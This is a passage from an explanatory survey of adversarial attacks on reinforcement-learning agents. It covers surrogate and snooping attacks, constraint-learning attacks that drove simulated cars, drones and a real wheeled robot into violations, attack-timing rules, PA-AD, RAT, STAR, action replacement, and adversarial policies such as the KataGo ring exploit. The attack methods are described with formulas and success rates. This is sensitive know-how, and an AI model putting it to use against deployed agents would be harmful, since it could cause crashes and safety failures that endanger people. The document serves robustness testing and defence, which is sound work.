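Knowledge matters much less when the budget is small. At ε = 0.01, all four versions of the attack caused violations in about 5% of PointGoal episodes. The attacker has so few false readings to choose from that knowing more about the agent hardly helps. On all four systems, attackers who knew the transition function did slightly better at this budget than those who knew the policy. Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation, but the gaps are no larger than chance could produce in 500 runs.

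Jiang and colleagues ran MAD, the attack that searches for the biggest change in action, through a surrogate to match their own black-box attack. Its low figures therefore don't show how well it would do with the target's own policy.

Their black-box attacker also knows a lot. It has the exact rule that the agent learned from, which in these experiments amounts to the reward function. It can practise in the training environment without limit. During the attack, it reads every sensor correctly and can alter all of them. The attacker who reached 38.6% was grey-box by the usual definitions, including that of NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

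Jiang and colleagues tried the attack on four more agents, trained with methods that keep reward and cost separate. At ε = 0.15, it caused violations in 55% to 80% of episodes on PointGoal and the car task with full knowledge, and in 18% to 27% without it. They also ran Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack with a critic that the attacker had trained. At the same budget, this attack did more harm than the black-box reversed-rule attack in all eight combinations of agent and task, and more than twice as much on the car task. So an attacker who can't see inside the agent may do better with a learned estimate of future cost than with the written rule and a one-step plan, if there is a cost signal to learn from.

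Lowering the reward works best in Cart-Pole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. At ε = 0.03, a learned attack that lowers reward made every run fail, while the reversed-rule attack made 46% fail. A special safety attack is useful when the task and safety conflict, but in Cart-Pole a falling pole is both the task failure and the safety failure.

### Why a stand-in works at all

A false reading computed on one network often fools another network trained for a related task. Researchers call this transfer, and every attack through a surrogate depends on it. Huang and colleagues had shown that transfer works against game-playing agents when the attacker can train its own agent on the same game. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studies an attacker that has no access to the game for training. This attacker can alter the screen images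 that reach the agent, but otherwise it only eavesdrops on some of the signals that pass between the agent and the game.

What it overhears determines which stand-in it can train:

- If it sees the screen and the agent's actions, it trains an imitator, which predicts the agent's next action.
- If it sees the screen and the rewards, it trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow from the current screen.
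- If it sees only the screen, it trains a network to predict the next image. The movement of the agent's own paddle or submarine is part of that image, so the network has to learn something about how the agent plays.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested attacks through these stand-ins on four Atari games. They first trained the target agents to cope with random noise, so that a drop in score would reflect more than a general sensitivity to altered images. Attacks through the imitator lowered scores about as much as attacks through a full surrogate agent trained on the game. The other two stand-ins generally needed larger changes to the images for the same effect. But in Breakout, where the next image follows exactly from the current one, the image predictor roughly matched the imitator, even though it had no information about the agent's goal.

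The proposed explanation is that a stand-in only needs to rely on the same parts of the input as the target, even if it makes different decisions, so that changes that disrupt one also disrupt the other. Maps of which pixels mattered to each network in the game Seaquest fit this idea, with the imitator's map closest to the target's.

They also found that a many-step search did worse than they expected compared with a single step. They suspect that a longer search exploits quirks of the stand-in that the target doesn't share. If so, the standard advice to use many steps holds when the attacker has the target network, but is less certain when the attack has to transfer from a stand-in.

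These experiments measured lost points in games. They show that harmful changes transfer, but an attacker who wants to cause safety violations also needs some idea of what counts as one.

### Learning what is forbidden from safe behaviour

Fan and colleagues give their attacker no safety rule, cost signal or access to the target agent. Its only information about the target is 20 recorded episodes of ordinary, safe operation. It can also train its own agent in an environment that matches the task, including the task reward. Because the recordings contain few violations or none, the attacker has to infer what is forbidden from what the target never does. The attacker trains three networks.

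The constraint network scores how far an observation looks out of bounds. The attacker lets its own learner loose in the matching environment and compares where it goes with where the recorded agent went. The network learns to output −1 for recorded observations and +1 for the learner's, by minimising the average of

(ĉ(o) + 1)² over recorded observations, and (ĉ(o) − 1)² over the learner's observations

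The learner then trains again, with a penalty for observations that score above zero, and the comparison is repeated. If speeding earns reward and the recorded agent never speeds, speeding is probably forbidden. But the observations are labelled only by which agent they came from, not by whether they were dangerous. The learner gets just 40 episodes of practice in the simulated robot tasks, so some of the differences the network learns may reflect the learner's lack of skill.

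The surrogate is the same learner after its last round of training. It costs the attacker nothing extra.

The dynamics network predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. It learns from the recordings alone.

At each time step, the attacker chains the three together and searches for the change δ, within the budget, that maximises

ĉ( f( o, π_s(o + δ) ) )

The surrogate π_s picks an action from the altered observation, the dynamics network f predicts where that action leads from the true observation o, and the constraint network ĉ scores the result. The gradient is the product of the three networks' derivatives. The attacker has all three networks, so it computes the gradient itself and never tests an altered observation on the target before sending it.

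### Simulated cars and drones

Fan and colleagues attacked four of the cars and drones that Liu and colleagues released, in episodes of up to 300 steps, and one car in a driving simulator. At the largest budget in their main comparison, the mean episode cost rose from 0.1 to 257 on Car-Run, from 0 to 256 on Drone-Run, from 1.1 to 125 on Car-Circle and from 0.2 to 55 on Drone-Circle. In the driving simulator it rose from almost 0 to 12, which is small for episodes of up to 1,001 steps.

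Across five tasks with three budgets each, the attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 cases. In 7 of those 12, it also did more harm than the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the target's own critics. The comparison includes Drone-Circle only at budgets up to 0.05, because at larger budgets the early crashes described above lower the total cost even as the violation rate per step rises.

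Random noise outperformed the surrogate-based attack on Car-Run at a budget of 0.05 and on Drone-Run at 0.05 and 0.10. A separate test helps to explain why. Fan and colleagues replaced the surrogate with the target's own policy and kept the rest of the attack. They also tried "scrambled" constraint networks, trained on shuffled labels so there was nothing to learn. The table gives mean episode costs at a budget of 0.10.

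| | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 39 | 34 | 12 | 129 |
| Scrambled constraint, target's own policy | 53 | 50 | 15 | 84 |
| Learned constraint, target's own policy | 101 | 70 | 69 | 267 |
| Learned constraint, surrogate | 97 | 59 | 43 | 66 |

The learned constraint contributes to the attack, since it beats the scrambled version on every task. On Car-Circle, the surrogate works almost as well as the real policy. On Drone-Run, using the surrogate removes three quarters of the attack's effect and leaves it well below that of random noise. The attacker there seems to know which behavior to induce in the drone, but has a poor model of how to induce it.

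The recordings don't have to come from the target. Fan and colleagues used recordings from one agent to attack another that had been trained separately for the same task. They tested 11 pairings with three budgets each, and the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own recordings. A company that keeps its robot's logs secret therefore gains little if someone else publishes logs of a safe robot doing the same job. Fan and colleagues did not test whether this holds when the tasks or physical behaviour differ.

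The same test shows that the method can be unreliable. Over these 33 cases, the attack beat random noise 25 times with recordings borrowed from other agents but only 19 times with the target's own, a lower rate than 12 out of 15. On Car-Run, at a budget of 0.10, the attack caused no violations when it used one target's own recordings, but it raised the same target's cost to 130 when it used recordings from another car.

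### A robot on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues ran their physical trial on a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to drive itself around an indoor track. An encoder network compresses each image to 128 numbers. The policy takes these numbers, together with the measured speed and turning rate, and sets the throttle and steering. The attacker changed each of the 128 numbers by up to 0.1.

The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, typically after 93 of 300 steps. It never left the track in 20 runs without an attack, or in 5 runs with random noise of the same size. The next table shows how much access to the target's policy helped the attacker. "Violating steps" includes every step after the robot left the track.

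| Attack | Policy used in the search | Runs off the track | Violating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Fan and colleagues' attack | surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Fan and colleagues' attack | target's own | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| MAD | surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| MAD | target's own | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

The two attacks work equally well when the attacker has the target's own policy. Without it, MAD loses more than half its effect, while the constraint-network attack loses too little to distinguish from chance in five runs. One possible reason is that MAD uses the changes that most disrupt one particular network, and these may differ between networks. The constraint network pushes the robot towards places that a safe driver avoids, and the steering that leads there is much the same for any competent policy.

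The trial involved one robot on one track, in four sessions over two days. The attacker had access to the perception software and changed the encoder's output directly, not the camera's view. Someone with that access to a real robot may well be able to copy the policy too, and then the white-box figures would be the relevant ones. An attacker outside the robot, using a printed pattern or a lamp, would have to find a physical change that makes the encoder produce the right 128 numbers. Fan and colleagues did not attempt this.

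### Making the agent do a chosen thing

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, also start from recordings, but theirs show the behaviour the attacker wants. For example, to attack a robot arm that has learned to close a window, the attacker might record another arm opening one.

The attacker then trains an attack policy that replaces the true reading with a false one. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the attacked arm's behaviour from the recordings, and the attack policy is rewarded when the discriminator fails. As in Liu and colleagues' analysis, the frozen target is part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the attack policy without access to the target's weights. Yamabe and colleagues call the setting "black-box" when the attacker sees the target's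 observations and actions. In their "no-box" setting, the attacker sees only the observations, and the discriminator compares how the scene changes from one step to the next.

The "no-box" attacker has more access than its name suggests, because it trains against the running target, sending it thousands of false readings and watching what happens. Fan and colleagues' attacker has no contact with the target before the attack begins, but the no-box attacker cannot see the target's actions, so the two are hard to rank by access.

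Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on ten robot-arm tasks, each time trying to make the arm do the opposite of its job. They rescaled every reading to a common spread and set the budget at 0.3. On average, the arm completed the attacker's task in 58% of episodes in the black-box setting and 55% in the no-box setting. The attack succeeded every time on three tasks, such as making the arm close a drawer, but never made it open one. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the failures to the distance between the arm's normal behavior and the behavior the attacker wants.

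A white-box attack on the same arms succeeded in only 11% of episodes. It had access to the target's policy and the desired policy, and at each step it searched for the reading that would bring the target's action closest to the desired one. Often no such reading existed within the budget. Even with full knowledge, an attack can be weak if it searches only one step at a time, whereas the trained attack policy can work towards its goal over many steps.

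When the agent sees images, the attacker with more access regains the advantage. In a small maze game, the attacks were meant to make a deliberately mediocre agent play well. When the agent saw coordinates, the black-box attack raised its score from 0.44 to 0.94. When a similar agent saw the maze as a picture, the black-box attack raised its score only from 0.37 to 0.48, while a learned white-box attack raised it to 0.92. An attack policy has far more to learn when it must choose a value for every pixel, and access to the target's gradients removes the need for much of that learning.

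The attacker can choose any behaviour, so the method isn't limited to safety. In experiments similar to the tempting policies described earlier, Yamabe and colleagues trained simulated walking robots to a moderate level, as a developer might do to limit their speed, then used recordings of a faster robot for the attack. The attack raised a one-legged hopper's reward from 1,405 to 3,198. The researchers didn't measure a safety cost, so it is unclear how dangerous the faster hopping was.

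### Why a developer should test with full access

A developer already has the weights, the cost function and the simulator, and has good reason to use them when attacking the agent. An insider can send any false reading that an outsider can, so at a given budget the best white-box attack is at least as harmful as the best black-box one. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case and show whether a protection works. Secrecy can also fail after the test, if someone steals the weights or trains a good surrogate from published recordings.

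That argument applies to the best possible attacks, and real attacks fall short of them. On the indoor track, the attack with no access drove the robot off far more often than the one that used the target's own cost critic. Whenever an attack with less access does better, the search behind the other attack has missed a stronger one, and the developer should fix that search before trusting its result. Black-box attacks are an easy way to catch this. Learned attacks also vary with their training settings, so Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, test each agent against a large and varied set of attackers that adapt to it, and judge the agent by its worst result.

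The strongest white-box test a developer can run uses several attacks: one guided by the cost critic, one that maximises reward, one that changes the action as much as possible, and a trained attack policy that can plan ahead. Yamabe and colleagues' attack policies took about six hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, but could then produce each false reading quickly, with a single pass through a network. Their step-by-step search needed no training but took 37 seconds per episode.

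Realistic tests help the developer decide what to do first. In Jiang and colleagues' car task, the violation rate was 90% for an attacker with the policy and the transition function, and 33% for one with the policy alone. From these rates, a developer can tell that the weakness is real and that an accurate model of the car's physics would help an attacker. But the physics is hard to keep secret, because anyone who buys the same kind of car can measure it.

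## How does an attack find the states and moments where an agent is weakest?

Most of the attacks described so far falsify every reading in an episode. This is often wasteful, because an agent may pass through only a few states where one wrong action does lasting harm. Suppose a car drives for eight steps along a wide road that crosses a narrow bridge. The table gives hypothetical probabilities of a crash if an attacker makes the car steer badly at one step and then leaves it alone.

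| Step | Position | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide road | 0% |
| 2 | Wide road | 0% |
| 3 | Wide road | 1% |
| 4 | Wide road | 2% |
| 5 | Approach to the bridge | 10% |
| 6 | On the bridge | 70% |
| 7 | On the bridge | 60% |
| 8 | Wide road | 1% |

Suppose the car recovers fully from every mistake that doesn't crash it. An attack on all eight steps then causes a crash 90% of the time, and an attack on only steps 6 and 7 causes one 88% of the time. An attack on two evenly spaced steps, 4 and 8, causes one only 3% of the time.

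An operator is less likely to notice a short attack than a long one. Short attacks are also more useful for debugging, because a developer can trace a crash that follows a single false reading to one decision. But a 300-step episode has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible sets of steps to attack, so the attacker needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Rules for choosing the moment

The simplest rule is to attack every nth step. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their world, uses this rule to find the lowest frequency of tampering that destabilises an agent. This measures how errors build up, but it doesn't account for which states are dangerous. In the road example above, the result would depend on whether an attacked step happened to fall on the bridge.

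An early rule based on the agent's own behaviour comes from Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. At each step they compute the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

The attacker tampers only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold, on the assumption that a well-trained policy strongly favours one action only when the choice matters. For agents that estimate a value Q for each action instead of a probability, Lin and colleagues first convert the values into probabilities proportional to e^Q. For example, when the ball in Pong is near the paddle, the values of up, stay and down might be 2, 0 and −1. The probabilities are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so c(s), the gap between the highest and lowest, is 0.80. When the ball is across the screen, values of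 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 would give a gap of only 0.03.

In five Atari games, this attack lowered the score as much as attacking every step did, while tampering with about 25% of the steps on average. That result measures lost reward, and the rule is less suited to attacks on safety. For example, a car's policy may strongly favour accelerating on an empty straight, where braking would reduce the reward but endanger nobody. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the rule also needs a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't work for a continuous steering angle.

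To look for danger instead, an attacker can consult the cost critic. Adaptive MAD, described earlier, tampers where the predicted cost is highest. But a car already sliding into a barrier has a high predicted cost whatever it does next, so tampering there achieves nothing. On the bridge, a car that steers well has a low predicted cost even though one bad action could be fatal. The gap between the predicted costs of the worst and best actions tells these two cases apart:

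maxₐ Q_c(s, a) − minₐ Q_c(s, a)

It is close to zero for the sliding car and large on the bridge. It is still only as good as the critic.

### Looking several steps ahead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues replace such rules with a forecast. They train a network to predict the next state, and at each step they simulate every possible sequence of N wrong actions, followed by the agent's normal behaviour. They compare the state M steps ahead with the one the agent would otherwise have reached:

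damage = | T(attacked state) − T(normal state) |

T is a measure of danger that the attacker chooses for the task. In the driving simulator TORCS, it is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker goes ahead only if the damage exceeds a threshold. In one example, no attack sequence meets this condition at step 36, but one at step 64 does, and it would carry the car far off centre by step 67.

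One attacked step was enough in TORCS, and two were enough in Pong and Breakout. The formal aim was to reduce reward, but distance from the centre is closer to a safety measure than a game score is. The formula is flawed because it takes the absolute value, so an attack that brought a straying car back to the centre would also count as damage.

They also trained a network, the antagonist, to decide when and how to attack. It learns from the agent's reward, so nobody has to define T. In four simulated robot tasks, it needed to attack at fewer than five steps.

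Learning when to attack doesn't always help. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trains an attacker to jam a controller's signals, and counts crashes instead of lost reward. The controller follows fixed equations rather than a learned policy, but the attacker faces the same timing problem. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, the learned attacker jammed immediately and continuously. At the 95% level, it needed 34 and 35 time steps of jamming to cause a crash, slightly more than the 30 needed by a simple attacker that jammed from the start. On a simulated quadrotor, it needed 31, compared with more than 80 for the simple attacker. It waited one step, usually split its jamming into two bursts, and crashed the quadrotor in every episode. Presumably timing matters more for a quadrotor than for a balanced pole, which is about as easy to topple at one moment as at another.

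### Testing every input at every step

A developer with a simulator can also measure the weak moments directly. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, do this in four stages:

1. They run the trained agent and record 10,000 observations, with 5% of its actions chosen at random so that it also reaches unusual states.
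2. They alter one input of one observation at a time, using the fast gradient sign method.
3. If the agent's action changes, they simulate the rest of the episode without further tampering.
4. They compare the outcome with that of the untouched episode, and average the differences for each input and each time step.

The test case is CyberStrike, a game in which the agent directs four hackers against a network of eight nodes and has to work out which nodes defend which. The outcome measure is the number of enemy nodes left at the end. Of the ten most damaging inputs, eight belonged to the agent's map of the defences. The worst recorded whether node 3 defends node 2. An agent that misses this link may send a hacker against a defended node and lose the hacker.

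Attacks on that input did the most damage at steps 10 and 15, but at steps 0 and 1 they seemed to help the agent. One possible reason is that the map starts out blank and node 3 does defend node 2, so an early "false" reading may have filled in a true link the agent had not yet discovered.

Bissey and colleagues also plotted the observations by the network activity they produced. Attacks tended to do more damage when the observation fell in a sparse part of the plot, which suggests that the agent had trained less on such situations.

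All of these results concern the outcome of a game, but the method works with any property that a developer can compute by the end of an episode. It could also count safety violations, for example. However, it tests only one altered input per episode, so it would miss a weakness that takes two changes to expose. Testing chains of attacks would multiply the number of simulations, which is already large enough to require sampling.

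### PA-AD: choose the mistake, then find the reading

Some failures need a series of small errors, each harmless alone, that lead the agent into a trap. A trained attack policy can plan such a series, but it works poorly when the agent sees images. Against the Atari agents that Lin and colleagues attacked, it would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step (four frames of 84 × 84 pixels), while an Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions.

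Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, take advantage of this difference. A false reading does harm only by changing the agent's action probabilities, so their method, PA-AD, searches for the most harmful change in those probabilities and leaves the pixels to a separate optimiser. It has two parts:

- The director is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It sees the true state and picks a direction d in which to shift the agent's action probabilities.
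- The actor needs no training. It searches within the budget for the reading s̃ that shifts the probabilities furthest in that direction.

In symbols, the actor solves

maximise ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖, with π(s̃) − π(s) pointing along d

Suppose a car steers left, straight or right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the director specifies a shift from left to right. One reading within the budget changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Another changes them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a larger shift in the same direction, so the actor selects it over the first. A third changes them to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The actor rejects this reading, even though it changes the probabilities most, because it shifts probability from left to straight. If the agent always takes its top-rated action, the director specifies an action and the actor looks for a reading that produces it.

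The director's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Because the director trains with the actor in place, it also learns which mistakes the actor can cause within the budget. The two-stage attack by Jiang and colleagues lacks this feedback.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that a perfect director and actor together form the strongest possible attack within the budget. They trained a director and an actor and compared them with other attacks on simulated walking robots. The table shows mean rewards per episode. "Retrained critic" is the attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues described earlier, and SA-RL trains one attack policy to produce the false readings directly.

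| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Retrained critic | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD does the most damage to three of the four robots. SA-RL does more damage on HalfCheetah, so the PA-AD attack trained there fell short of the strongest attack that the theorem guarantees. PA-AD's advantage is greatest on Ant, which has 111 inputs, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots.

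The difference is even larger with images. One Pong agent normally won every point, for a score of 21. PA-AD made it lose every point, for a score of −21, by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002. With the same amount of training, SA-RL only lowered the score to 20. An attacker could make a change this small only in software, as with the change of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues tested.

None of these figures measures safety. An ant with a reward of −2,580 is failing badly at its task, but we can't tell from the reward whether it fell or hit anything. A developer could reward the director with the agent's cost instead. The actor never uses the reward, so the rest of the method would stay the same and the proof would apply to cost.

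More recently, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to coordinate the false readings over time. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, they use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to make each change depend on earlier ones. Their attack matches or beats standard ones on Atari games, simulated robots and a football game, again measured by reward.

### Steering the agent towards a chosen behaviour

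An attack that lowers reward can make an agent safer. *RAT* (Bai, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. The attack that lowers its reward the most may just keep it away from the coins, while a dangerous attack would make it walk into the bomb.

Lin and colleagues had already tried luring game-playing agents to chosen states by planning a series of actions and then forging images to make the agents take them. This worked more than 70% of the time in three of five games when the target was less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in two games with random enemies, whose movements were hard to predict.

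RAT aims at a whole behaviour. It trains three networks together. The first, the intention policy, demonstrates what the attacker wants. It learns from comparisons, in which a person looks at two short clips and picks the better one. (In the experiments, a script made the choices.) The second, the adversary, alters the agent's readings to make it act like the intention policy. The third, the weighting function h, decides how much each state counts in the adversary's training. The adversary minimises

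E[ h(s) · D( π_attacked(· | s) ‖ π_intention(· | s) ) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training adjusts h to give more weight to states where a closer match brings the attacked agent nearer to the attacker's goal.

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on robot arms. In four tasks, RAT made the arm move an object to the wrong place in 73% to 91% of episodes. In four others, it made the arm do the opposite of its job in 92% to 99% of episodes. Its success rate averaged 89% over all eight tasks, compared with 57% for SA-RL, even though SA-RL had the true reward for the attacker's goal. SA-RL did better on one task, Window Close, where it succeeded in 99% of episodes and RAT in 73%.

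The search for pivotal states contributed little to RAT's success. When Bai and colleagues removed the weighting function that performs this search, average success on four tasks fell only from 90% to 86%, and on one task it rose. Removing the intention policy instead cut the average to 11%. RAT's strength seems to come mainly from having a full demonstration of the target behaviour. These rates measure how often the arm did what the attacker chose, so they would measure safety only if the chosen behaviour were itself a safety violation.

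### Choosing which inputs to change

An attacker can also concentrate on the inputs that matter most. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a wheeled robot that has to avoid hazards. An attack spread over all the robot's sensors caused small detours, but the robot still reached its goal. When the same attack budget was concentrated on what lay in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never arrived.

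Their attack, STAR, trains a network to divide the inputs into critical and less critical ones, and the division can change from step to step. The change to input i is

ε · mᵢ(s) · (+1 or −1)

The gradient determines the sign of each change. The factor mᵢ is β for critical inputs and 1 − β for the others, so with β = 0.75, critical inputs change by 0.75ε and the others by 0.25ε.

STAR was tested on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, with reward and falls measured separately. The table also shows DI²-FGSM, the rival attack that reduced the robots' reward the most.

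| Robot | Attack | Reward per step | Falls per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | None | 0.941 | 4.6 |
| Aliengo | DI²-FGSM | 0.674 | 12.3 |
| Aliengo | STAR | 0.622 | 14.2 |
| ANYmal | None | 1.141 | 0.25 |
| ANYmal | DI²-FGSM | 0.782 | 6.2 |
| ANYmal | STAR | 0.714 | 7.5 |

STAR cuts the reward by similar amounts, 34% for Aliengo and 37% for ANYmal. (The paper gives 45% for ANYmal because it divides by Aliengo's normal reward.) But the fall rate triples for Aliengo and rises thirtyfold for ANYmal, a difference that reward alone doesn't show. Aliengo was already unsteady without an attack, falling about once every 215 steps. Episodes end at a fall or after 400 steps, so most of Aliengo's normal episodes must have ended in a fall.

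STAR mostly altered the readings for body orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that may follow the robot's stride. So it seems to have learned something about timing as well, although it has no explicit timing rule.

### Replacing the action itself

Observation attacks work through the agent's own network. An action-replacement attack bypasses it. The attacker first trains an attack policy in the same environment with cost as its reward, so that the policy learns to violate the safety constraint as much as possible. The target agent then runs as usual, but at selected steps the attacker discards its action and substitutes the attack policy's:

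aₜ = the attack policy's action if bₜ = 1, and the target agent's action if bₜ = 0

The attacker can set bₜ using any of the timing rules above or pick steps at random. Rahman and colleagues train this kind of attack policy for AdvEx-RL, their method of making agents safer.

This attack tests how dangerous a wrong action is in a given state, and whether the agent recovers once it is back in control. It doesn't test whether the agent would ever choose that action. Even a perfect driver will crash if someone else turns the wheel on a bridge, so a violation under this attack is not in itself evidence of a fault in the policy. The share of replaced actions also matters, because all agents get the same result if the attacker replaces every action.

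A concentrated attack can be weaker than a diffuse one because the agent may have time to recover. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) studies a milder attack, which adds limited changes to the agent's actions instead of replacing them. Strong changes at a few moments generally did less harm than weaker changes spread over many. In one example, a concentrated attack shut off a simulated moon lander's upward thrust, but the agent could sometimes fire the thrusters again in time. Under a continuous attack, it had no chance to. In the bridge example, the car was assumed to recover fully from every mistake it survives. When mistakes add up, spreading the attack out can do more harm.

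A developer can use action replacement to narrow the search for weak points. As Sun, Zheng and colleagues note, a false reading and a replaced action both amount to a change in the agent's policy. A false reading does harm only through the action it leads the agent to take, and the attacker could have substituted that action directly. So if no replaced action does harm at a given step, no false reading at that step can either. Where a replaced action is dangerous, an observation attack can show whether a sensor error of realistic size would make the agent choose it.

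This shortcut needs an attack policy good enough to find the dangerous actions. It can also fail for agents with memory. *ARB4WM* warns that a corrupted reading may persist in such an agent's internal state and affect many later actions.

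## How can another player make a strong agent fail?

The attacks described so far tamper with the target agent's readings or override its actions. An attack policy can instead control another player in the target's world, with the same moves as any other player, and learn to create situations that the target handles badly. Similarly, a driver in the next lane can't tamper with a self-driving car's cameras or take over its steering, but can change the real situation that the cameras show by choosing where to drive.

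### Why a frozen target is easier to attack

When two players learn at the same time, a trick that works now may fail later because the other player has adapted. An attacker doesn't have this problem if the target's weights stay fixed.

Suppose an attacker is trying to trip a runner that, in a certain situation, swerves left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. If the attacker lies down on the left, it trips the runner on half of the left swerves and a tenth of the right ones, so its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. If it lies down on the right, the chance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. By trying both many times, the attacker can learn that left is better, much as it would learn the effect of gravity. If the runner were still learning, it would start to swerve right more often, and the attacker's chance of success on the left would fall below 0.38.

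In general, if a is the attacker's action, b is the target's, and T gives the probability of each next state s′, the attacker faces a world that behaves like this:

T_attacker(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Nothing on the right-hand side changes during the attack, so the target is part of the attacker's environment and the two-player game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. The same was true of the trained observation attacks described earlier. If the target has a memory, that memory is part of the state.

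In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction to attack simulated robots. They argue that a frozen target is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

### Opponents that never stand up

Other researchers had trained these robots by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. The robots had spent between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps facing opponents that were trying to beat them, which might be expected to make them hard to exploit. Gleave and colleagues trained each attack policy for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it only for winning.

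In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The attack policy, playing the blocker, stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The attack policy wins 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. In a penalty shoot-out, a goalkeeper controlled by an attack policy also stays on the ground.

In sumo wrestling, a player that falls loses at once, so the attack policy kneels in the middle of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one wrestler fell over while trying to tackle it. Two others lost to it in 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than they lost to the best ordinary opponents.

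To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from it. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position, and changed nothing else.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker wins | Attack policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | at most 1% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it becomes almost unbeatable against the attack policy, although it does worse against an ordinary blocker. The attack therefore works through what the runner sees, not by getting in its way.

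The runner probably doesn't fall just because its opponent is unfamiliar, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in the running and sumo games. Gleave and colleagues also modelled the normal activity inside the targets' networks. The attack policies produced the least typical activity, but random opponents came close. Unusual activity alone is therefore not enough to make the runner fall, so the attack policy must cause a particular kind.

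Targets may be more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of their inputs. In sumo, the attack worked much less well on four-legged "ants", which observe 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, than on humanoids, which observe 24. This is weak evidence, since a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

Training the runner further against a mixture of the attack policy and ordinary opponents cut the attack's win rate to about 10%, although the ordinary blocker's rose to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attack policy against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the original attack policy, but by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

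### KataGo's blind spot

These robots were not especially skilled. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a highly skilled agent also has such weaknesses, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

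KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The attack policy also searches, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access, because the attacker can run the network on any position but can't see its weights. The attack policy started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones.

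The first successful attack policy tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the scoring rules still favoured the attacker. The policy won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the attack policy lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But a new attack policy, trained against the patched program, exposed a much deeper weakness.

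The new attack policy builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, and the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses one move before it loses the ring.

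More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attack policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

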